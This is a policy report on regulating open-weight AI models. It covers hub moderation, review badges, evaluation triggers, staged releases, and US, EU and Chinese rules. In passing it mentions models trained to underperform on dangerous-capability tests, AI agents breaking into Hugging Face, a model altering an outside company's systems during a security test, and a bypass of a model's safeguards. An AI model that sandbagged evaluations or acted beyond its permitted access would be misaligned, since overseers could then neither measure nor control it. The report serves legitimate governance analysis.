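GitHub's current policy, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, making child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images or violent extremist propaganda. Staff consider how the developer configured and marketed the project, its documentation, the sites it links to and the support the developer gives. The policy addresses Gorwa and Veale's criticism that GitHub's earlier rules did not distinguish a tool from the images it could make.

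Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the company's terms, had recorded no change to it by late October 2026. One clause, which seems to be aimed at Australian users, requires people to reduce the risk that an upload could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material before they upload it. Hugging Face can remove content, suspend accounts or lower a model's ranking. It can also act against material outside its listed categories.

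For models that users flag as high risk, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes milder steps, such as asking the developer to gate the model or make it private. The company's *Moderation* page explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This makes decisions easier to scrutinise, but a woman who reports a model of herself may draw more people to it.

Enforcement still lags behind the rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, with file names that made the purpose obvious. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models after it banned models of real people. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate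 the copies that users had moved to its platform.

### Who would apply, and why

Developers currently seem to gain little from good documentation. The position paper found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card covered governance topics, with popularity explaining less than 1% of the variation. The developer's identity mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards, for example, used more safety-related terms than Qwen's. Documentation could still have an effect that the study missed, because it included only very popular models and counted keywords rather than useful information.

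Some users may prefer fewer safeguards. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, studied Hugging Face's Spaces, demos that run in a web browser. In June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 tasks and used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit material, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

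The researchers also set up their own image-editing demos, which recorded requests but never produced an image. Of 1,081 requests in a week, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or sexualise a person in the picture. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the requests and the researchers checked only a sample. Still, a developer who added a filter to such a demo would probably lose most users, and a ranking by likes or downloads would then place the safer version lower.

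A badge for reviewed models could offer a different reward, but it is informative only if applying is worth the cost for careful developers and not for careless ones. Suppose the badge brings a developer $10,000 of extra business. A careful developer who already has test results and training records might spend $3,000 on an application, while a careless one who has to run the tests and reconstruct the records might spend $30,000. Only the careful developer would apply. If the hub accepted an unchecked form instead, both could apply for almost nothing and the badge would be worthless. The reviewer therefore has to repeat at least some of the tests, because making up results costs much less than running the tests.

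Hobbyists who give their models away, by contrast, gain no business from a badge, so even careful ones won't pay $3,000 for it. Most unreviewed models would therefore be harmless, and buyers couldn't treat a missing badge as a warning.

Hospitals and banks could reward review by buying only software that uses reviewed models, and insurers could charge less to companies that use such models. A hub could easily rank reviewed models higher in its search results. Review status would also be harder to manipulate than popularity. Hugging Face forbids offering rewards for likes, but the fake Privacy Filter still topped its trending list, probably with inflated downloads.

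There is little evidence yet that any of this would work. The position paper recommends badges and better visibility for well-documented models, but it leaves open how to design the incentives and whether its framework would reduce misuse. A hub could test part of this fairly cheaply by reviewing a few hundred models, showing the badge on a random half of those that passed, and comparing downloads over the next few months. To see whether badges change developers' behaviour, it would have to follow the developers for longer and check whether their later releases came with better tests.

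### Would people mistake a pass for an endorsement?

Users could easily assume that a model that has passed the minimum check is good, or that the hub recommends it. Hugging Face's "Safe" label on files that no scanner could read shows how a brief label can imply more than the checks established. Similarly, a customer who finds a community model in Microsoft's catalogue may not know that the terms class it as someone else's product.

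The simplest approach is to give no badge for passing the minimum check. If every model on the hub has to pass, a badge would appear on every page and wouldn't help anyone choose. The hub could keep the signed record of the tests on a separate page. Only the optional review would earn a visible label, which should name the reviewer, the date and what they examined. For example, "Documentation checked by the hub, March 2027" is less impressive than "Trusted" but harder to misunderstand.

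Some confusion would remain even without a badge, because people who know that a hub screens its models may become less careful with all of them.

### When optional review becomes compulsory

A more serious objection is that review may not be optional in practice. If the largest hub hid unreviewed models from its search results, or companies blocked them by default, a developer who wanted users would have to apply for review. The hub's preferences about content, licences or politics would then act much like mandatory rules, as Apple's did when App Review was the only ordinary way onto an iPhone. Nvidia's conflict of interest as Hugging Face's prospective owner would make this worse.

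This problem is partly inherent in optional review. Nobody will apply for a badge unless it brings some benefit, and the greater the benefit, the greater the disadvantage of not having one. No rule can completely remove the pressure to apply, but a hub could limit it by keeping unreviewed models in its ordinary search results and letting users choose to filter them out. A company could still require its own staff to use reviewed models.

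The hub should also accept reviews from several independent organisations that work to a published standard. A developer who thought one reviewer was biased or too expensive could go to another. But because developers pay for the reviews, they may choose the most lenient reviewer. The hub would therefore need to recheck a sample of each reviewer's decisions and drop any reviewer who regularly approved models that didn't meet the standard.

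## Which models should face more than the minimum check?

General models close to the frontier should face a deeper evaluation, and so should specialised tools for hazardous fields such as virology. A hub can find most of them by testing for dangerous skills, and can use training compute and the model's subject as backups. The developer's size and the number of downloads are much poorer guides.

### Five possible triggers

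A trigger is a fact about a model that leads to deeper evaluation, which for the most capable models means a worst-case test. The fact must be available before the weights are public, but it doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models trained from scratch | Skills from later training or from another model's answers | Report only the original training run |
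| Tests of dangerous skills | Capable models of any size | Dangers that nobody has written a test for | Train the model to do badly on the test |
| Developer size | Well-funded companies | One person who modifies a powerful model | Upload through a small company or personal account |
| Downloads | Widely used models | Every new release | Spread the downloads over several copies |
| Hazardous field | Specialised tools, including small ones | General models that know the same subject | Leave the subject off the model's page |

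Training compute can be a misleading measure of a model's capabilities, as GLM-5.3 shows. According to Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Z.ai had added exercises in finding flaws, but the skill grew faster than it expected. A trigger that counted only the compute used in the main run would have treated the two models as the same.

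A developer can also benefit from compute that someone else paid for. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its first model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

The design of the largest models lowers their compute too. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights but uses only 40 billion of them for each token. A hypothetical model of the same design, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need:

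6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Compute is still worth asking about because a developer can estimate it before training and plan the tests early.

Tests of dangerous skills are more direct, but the results depend heavily on which test is used. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from deeplearning.ai, reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on a widely used index of general ability in August 2026. They were also close on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. Z.ai reported 84.5% for its own model and 80.0% for Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. American and British government testers had examined Kimi K3 in July and found that it never ran code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The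 best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. A trigger should therefore measure the steps closest to harm, and a hub should run the test itself where it can, since developers choose which results to publish.

A small developer's model may need an evaluation, because one person with rented computers can make a powerful model more dangerous once a large company has published it. Since small developers can least afford evaluations, a developer's size is a better basis for deciding who pays for one than whether it is needed.

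Evaluations triggered by download counts would come too late. In early September, soon after Z.ai published the weights, the Hugging Face model card *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month. A threshold of 100,000 would have triggered an evaluation only after 100,000 downloads that could not be recalled. Popularity is also a poor measure of danger. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Download counts are more useful for deciding which existing models to recheck first when a better test appears.

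A trigger based on a model's field covers tools that the compute trigger would miss, since a model that designs proteins can be far smaller than a leading chatbot. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) suggests that much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out for itself. If so, a small model trained on those documents could pose more risk than its size implies. The company calls this an open research question. The field trigger would also flag plenty of legitimate medical research, so it should lead to a specialist's opinion rather than a refusal.

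### What a release adds

Even a dangerous skill may add little danger if everyone can already get it elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the addition marginal risk. It is the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it, and apply them to fake intimate images:

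1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates takedowns between them.
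4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** People can fine-tune an open model on one person, and others can then use the result without any skill.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Nobody can withdraw general image models that run on a phone, but platforms can remove models tailored to this purpose.
6. **State the uncertainties.** People will keep misusing models that are already public, whatever safeguards future ones have.

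The marginal risk was therefore considerable. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and there was no known case of criminals successfully using open models for this purpose. Their judgement also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

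That assessment is now out of date. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, August 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Z.ai and its partners have used GLM models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, the oldest about 40 years old. The six steps are still useful, but any assessment based on them should include its date.

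The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. So the release added little to what the best models could do. But GLM-5.2, unlike Opus 4.6, did not remain under its developer's control. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed model's safeguards work.

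They don't offer marginal risk as a complete rule for releases. It doesn't weigh the benefits of publishing a model, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Small steps that add up

Wallace and colleagues' warning about comparing each release with the last applies to any rule based only on marginal risk. Suppose experts agree that a model scoring 60 on a test of hacking skill is too dangerous to publish. The best open model scores 40, and a hub accepts any release that adds no more than 5 points. After four releases, the best open model could score 60 even though every developer followed the rule.

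Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A hub could go further and set a limit that doesn't move when a new model comes out. It could then use marginal risk to decide how to treat models below the limit, but not to excuse a model above it.

A fixed limit may achieve little once a model above it is public, because an attacker who can already download that model hardly needs another. This objection is strong when the two models are alike, but a later one may be cheaper to run or easier to adapt. The objection is also a reason to take the most care over the first model that would cross the limit.

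### Four dimensions and three zones

The most detailed proposal for sorting open-weight models is the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It applies only to general-purpose models at or near the frontier, and asks about four things:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model, and what oversight exists there.
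- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from an ordinary user with a published jailbreak to an organisation with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model could do at worst, after a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover, for example by patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

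A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable another, depending on how strong defences are.

The framework sets the capability threshold lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can block some misuse after release, which leaves a margin for error. Publishing the weights removes that margin and gives every type of attacker access at once.

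The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation, provided the risk from maliciously modified versions is also acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, society's wider defences are the only protection left.

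Developers should repeat the affected tests after a material change in the training data, post-training, design, tools or release method. This rule would have applied to the change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which would not have shown up in a count of the main training run's compute.

The framework gives no numbers for combining the four dimensions and doesn't specify how much lower the threshold for open weights should be. Two careful reviewers could easily put the same model in different zones, and a developer assessing its own model has a reason to prefer green.

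It also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This saves effort, but unlike the hub's fixed limit, this standard loosens whenever closed models improve. A model that would have needed an audit in January might need only a simplified evaluation by December, although it could do just as much harm.

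### How Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. It said on X that selected partners would get access first and that it would widen access "through a consistent and responsible process", Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. The weights would follow in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on safeguards. Meanwhile, paying customers could use the model on Z.ai's servers. The weights were on Hugging Face by early September.

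Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying open weights. His employer later wrote the framework with Z.ai, so he is not fully independent. The precedent is still important because a leading developer of open models had accepted that a release could wait for tests.

The delay gave defenders a short head start. Z.ai had worked with Chinese security teams since GLM-5.2 to find flaws in real software, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But flaws often take longer to fix everywhere than to find, and two weeks is little time for outside testing. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it finished 22 days after the model's release.

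Some of the protection also ended with the delay. Z.ai limited the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users and added systems to screen requests, but it can apply these controls only on its own service. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the published weights. Z.ai's model card also did not include the results of the safety assessments, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

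OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3's launch by warning that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His concern is reasonable given the model's scores, although OpenAI sells competing closed models and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

### Thinking Machines' path to open weights

Thinking Machines presents staged release as a way to gather evidence, with no guarantee that it ends in open weights. A developer might first let a few defenders use the model on its servers, then let vetted users fine-tune it there, then open it to the public under monitoring, and only then consider publishing the weights. At each stage it should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers offers many of the benefits of open weights, and the developer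 can still revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.

The company applied a marginal-risk test to Inkling. It ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. The results were comparable to those of existing open models, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It published Inkling's weights on 15 July and held back the weights of a smaller version until it had tested that too.

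This is more than most developers have done, but less demanding than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. The account describes training the model to comply, but not extra training in biology or hacking. The company also admits it has no complete standard for releases. It hasn't settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or how to measure whether society is ready.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* adds another possible stage, in which only verified users could get the weights of some future models, and only for approved purposes. The leak of Meta's LLaMA suggests that this restriction would hold only with a small group of users, and perhaps not for long.

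### Three American proposals

Voluntary staging depends on the developer's goodwill. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes that the United States require a review of every frontier model before release. Training volume and capability would determine which models count as frontier, and a model that failed the review could not be released.

Sexton considers two reviewers, CAISI and licensed private auditors. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but a government agency may be slow and the White House could interfere. He cites an export order of June 2026 that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around its safeguards. Private auditors might be more independent of politicians, but the developers would pay them. Either approach would need a stronger CAISI, and Sexton wants to raise its budget from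 $15 million to at least $100 million a year. The current budget would cover at most 15 tests on the scale of the $1 million attack that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

The memo doesn't discuss open weights. Sexton wants decisions to be reversible where possible, but that principle fits open weights badly because the government can reverse a refusal to release them but not an approval.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the government's voluntary review programme should cover open-weight models, which it apparently leaves out. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be odd to require less testing of version 1.2, since Meta couldn't withdraw the weights once they were published.

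Reviewers should test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, so that the review is still useful if users remove them after release. Critics say a review is pointless if users can do this. MacCarthy answers that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. His answer is incomplete, because the company behind a closed model can still notice the misuse and stop it.

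Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a voluntary exchange. AI companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Companies that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute accepts that only a narrow range of models would be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

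This is the only one of the three proposals that would give developers a reason to publish more. But a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to approve each model on time, and the exchange offers nothing to Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open models. This proposal could supplement a mandatory trigger but not replace one. Sexton's rule, with MacCarthy's extension to open weights, is the better starting point for a mandatory trigger.

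### Four uploads under the same rules

Suppose a hub puts every upload through the minimum check and then applies these rules:

- A new model needs an independent worst-case report if its training took more than 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or if it exceeds a fixed score on a short test of hacking or biology.
- A specialist looks at any model trained for a hazardous field, whatever its size.
- A modified copy can inherit the original's worst-case result, unless the change gives a reason to doubt it.

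The hub receives four hypothetical uploads:

| Upload | Trigger it meets | What the hub does |
|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier model | Compute and hacking score | Holds the weights until it has a report |
| Small model fine-tuned on Welsh | None | Publishes it after the minimum check |
| Image adapter trained on a named actress | None | Holds it under the minimum check's consent rule |
| Compressed copy of the near-frontier model | The original's triggers | Applies the decision on the original |

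The near-frontier model has the design described earlier and took 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The developer argues that a similar open model is already available. The hub takes this into account but still wants the report, because the model's hacking score is above the hub's fixed limit. If the report shows that a modified version would give attackers serious help, the developer can offer the model on its own servers while defenders prepare, or keep the weights private.

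A volunteer made the Welsh model by training a 9-billion-weight model on 20 million tokens of conversation. This took about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the hub's limit is nearly five million times higher. Training on 20 million tokens of virology protocols instead would have taken the same amount of compute, but the hub would have sent the model to a specialist.

The image adapter is tiny and contains no dangerous scientific knowledge, but it may be the most likely of the four to hurt someone soon. A worst-case study would add nothing, because the hub needs to know whether the actress agreed, and the minimum check should cover that.

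The compressed copy comes from an unrelated account. If the hub has approved the original and can reproduce the copy from it, the original's worst-case result also applies to the copy. If the original is still under evaluation, the copy probably comes from a leak, and the hub should refuse it. Compression to 4 bits per weight also shrinks the model from about 1.5 terabytes to about 380 gigabytes, which makes it easier to run. The hub should therefore reconsider its approval of the original before publishing the smaller copy if it gave that approval partly because few attackers could afford to run the model.

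## What do governments require before weights are published?

The United States, the European Union and China do not require developers to get approval before publishing a model's weights. The EU asks the most of open-weight developers, but its strictest duties apply only to models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. California requires a public report on the largest models. The US federal government runs a voluntary testing programme that, according to most reports, left out open-weight models when it began. China requires tests only for services that the public can use, so they don't cover the release of weights as a file.

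### Federal testing in the United States is voluntary

In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The order also directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study open weights. NTIA published the study, the US government's main one on the subject, in July 2024. It recommended against restricting the weights of the models then available, because NTIA had too little evidence that they added enough risk to justify restrictions. It also recommended that the government keep monitoring new models so that it could act if the evidence changed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

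In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, and in May the Trump administration signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access before release. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes a clause that rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, so officials can't use the order to stop a release. The test covers only hacking, so a model that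 could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not qualify.

### What the August framework covers

Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the White House, reports that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. It doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. The review lasts 30 days. During that time, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems.

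Reports differ on whose open-weight models are exempt from US testing. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the White House told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face testing. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies. If the framework covers only closed-source models, it excludes open-weight models from both countries, and each report may describe half of the exclusion.

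The exclusion may not have lasted. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies on the day of the meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include such models once they reached frontier capability. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this happened, because the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

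Including open-weight models would be worthwhile even if the review stayed voluntary. A month's warning would give officials time, before anyone can download a model, to tell software companies about flaws it can exploit. But the developer could still publish after a bad result, and the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have little reason to take part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". CAISI can test Chinese models without their developers' help, as it did with GLM-5.2, but only once the weights are public.

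Trump has since added another voluntary arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI companies signed on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, and to accept outside audits. The commitment to monitor deployment does little for open-weight models, because they run on other people's computers.

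A new group of federal officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that the group was considering how the government could independently verify companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

The government can act more forcefully through export controls, which halted access to two closed Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

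### State laws require a report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has no exemption for open weights. The law defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, as publishing its weights does.

The developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must add the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

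California's statute lets a developer publish the report before the model or at the same time, although Brookings describes the report as due before release. For an open-weight model, people may therefore already be downloading the weights when anyone outside the developer first reads the report. California officials can't refuse the release in either case.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and allows 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a related law, SB 315.

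These laws may miss even very capable open-weight models. The hypothetical near-frontier model described earlier, which uses 40 billion of its weights for each token, needed 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. California's threshold is about 14 times higher. To reach it, the developer would have to train the model on this many tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁴, or about 420 trillion

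### What Congress is considering

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Several proposals would let the government stop a release, which no state law described here does. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in summer 2026. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duties, each of which includes those below it:

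| Developer | Who would qualify | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly independent audit |
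| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion that has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years | Give a licensed outside verifier access to its records and assessments at any time |

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that the model would materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million a day.

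The summary doesn't mention open weights, so the bill would presumably cover open-weight models like any others. But its emergency power would work only if the Secretary knew about the danger before publication. A verifier would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but only very large developers would need one. A start-up could spend $9 billion on AI in three years and then publish its weights without a verifier. It would have to report catastrophic risks itself, and might not recognise them or want to report them.

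Another difficulty is that the bill defines catastrophic risk partly by what people can already get elsewhere. Help with a biological or cyber weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". This test resembles Kapoor and colleagues' idea of marginal risk, and could likewise let through a series of releases that each add only a little risk.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's main duties largely mirror those in the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act as the core of that draft without its sections on workforce, cybersecurity and research, which it says were probably there to win votes. It describes the bill as mainly a way to give the government more information about AI companies, with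 the emergency power as a "big stick".

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan is now revising the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The original bill would stop states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. The new version would override only weaker state laws and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

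Four other proposals take different approaches:

- **The SAFE AI Act** exists only as an outline, which two Democrats and a Republican published on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, and give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could set stricter rules, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
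- **The Senate draft** would make developers design the most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe releases. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from Reuters. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who should run the tests.
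- **Anthropic's draft bill** uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would itself be subject to the law.
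- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) presents it as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The last of these would affect open weights most, and Congress would need to specify whether the duty covered copies that people had already downloaded. If it did, it would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most advanced models. A duty that covered only the developer's servers would have no effect on those copies.

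None of these bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, although Trump can veto what they pass. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster.

### The EU's exemption ends at systemic risk

In the EU, publishing a model's weights for download counts as placing it on the market, just as offering it through an API does. The European Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads the model as its provider, even if someone else runs the hosting site. The AI Act therefore places the provider's duties on developers such as Alibaba or Mistral, not on Hugging Face.

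Since August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Under the guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or can generate images or video from text. Most models on a hub are too small to qualify, and few people who modify a larger one take on a provider's duties.

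Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. A developer who publishes weights under too restrictive a licence can therefore have all four duties, while one who places fewer restrictions on misuse may have only two. The exemption makes sense for a rule about documentation, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

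The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if more than 10²⁵ operations were used in training, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or reach. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it. It must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Protection from theft matters mainly before the provider publishes the weights, because anyone can download them afterwards.

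The near-frontier model in the example would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations if its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so it is much more likely to cover the leading open-weight models.

The Act doesn't describe how to test an open-weight model. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, gives more detail. Its signatories agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time of release, and to run evaluations that draw out as much of a model's ability as realistic attackers could. For published weights, this second commitment should mean a worst-case test. It is probably the closest any of the three jurisdictions has come to asking for one.

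The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall will not remove copies people have already downloaded.

The notification rule does give the Commission a chance to act earlier. Developers can predict how much compute training will use, so they will often have to notify the Commission well before the model is ready. Officials can then ask about the planned release. But the developer doesn't have to wait for officials to respond before publishing the weights, and a provider outside Europe might ignore them. The Commission could still fine that provider, and would have more influence if the provider also sold services in the EU.

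### China tests services

China's rules come closest to pre-release approval. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The process is officially a filing but works much like a licence, because a company generally must complete it before offering the service to the public. Regulators can later order the company to suspend the service.

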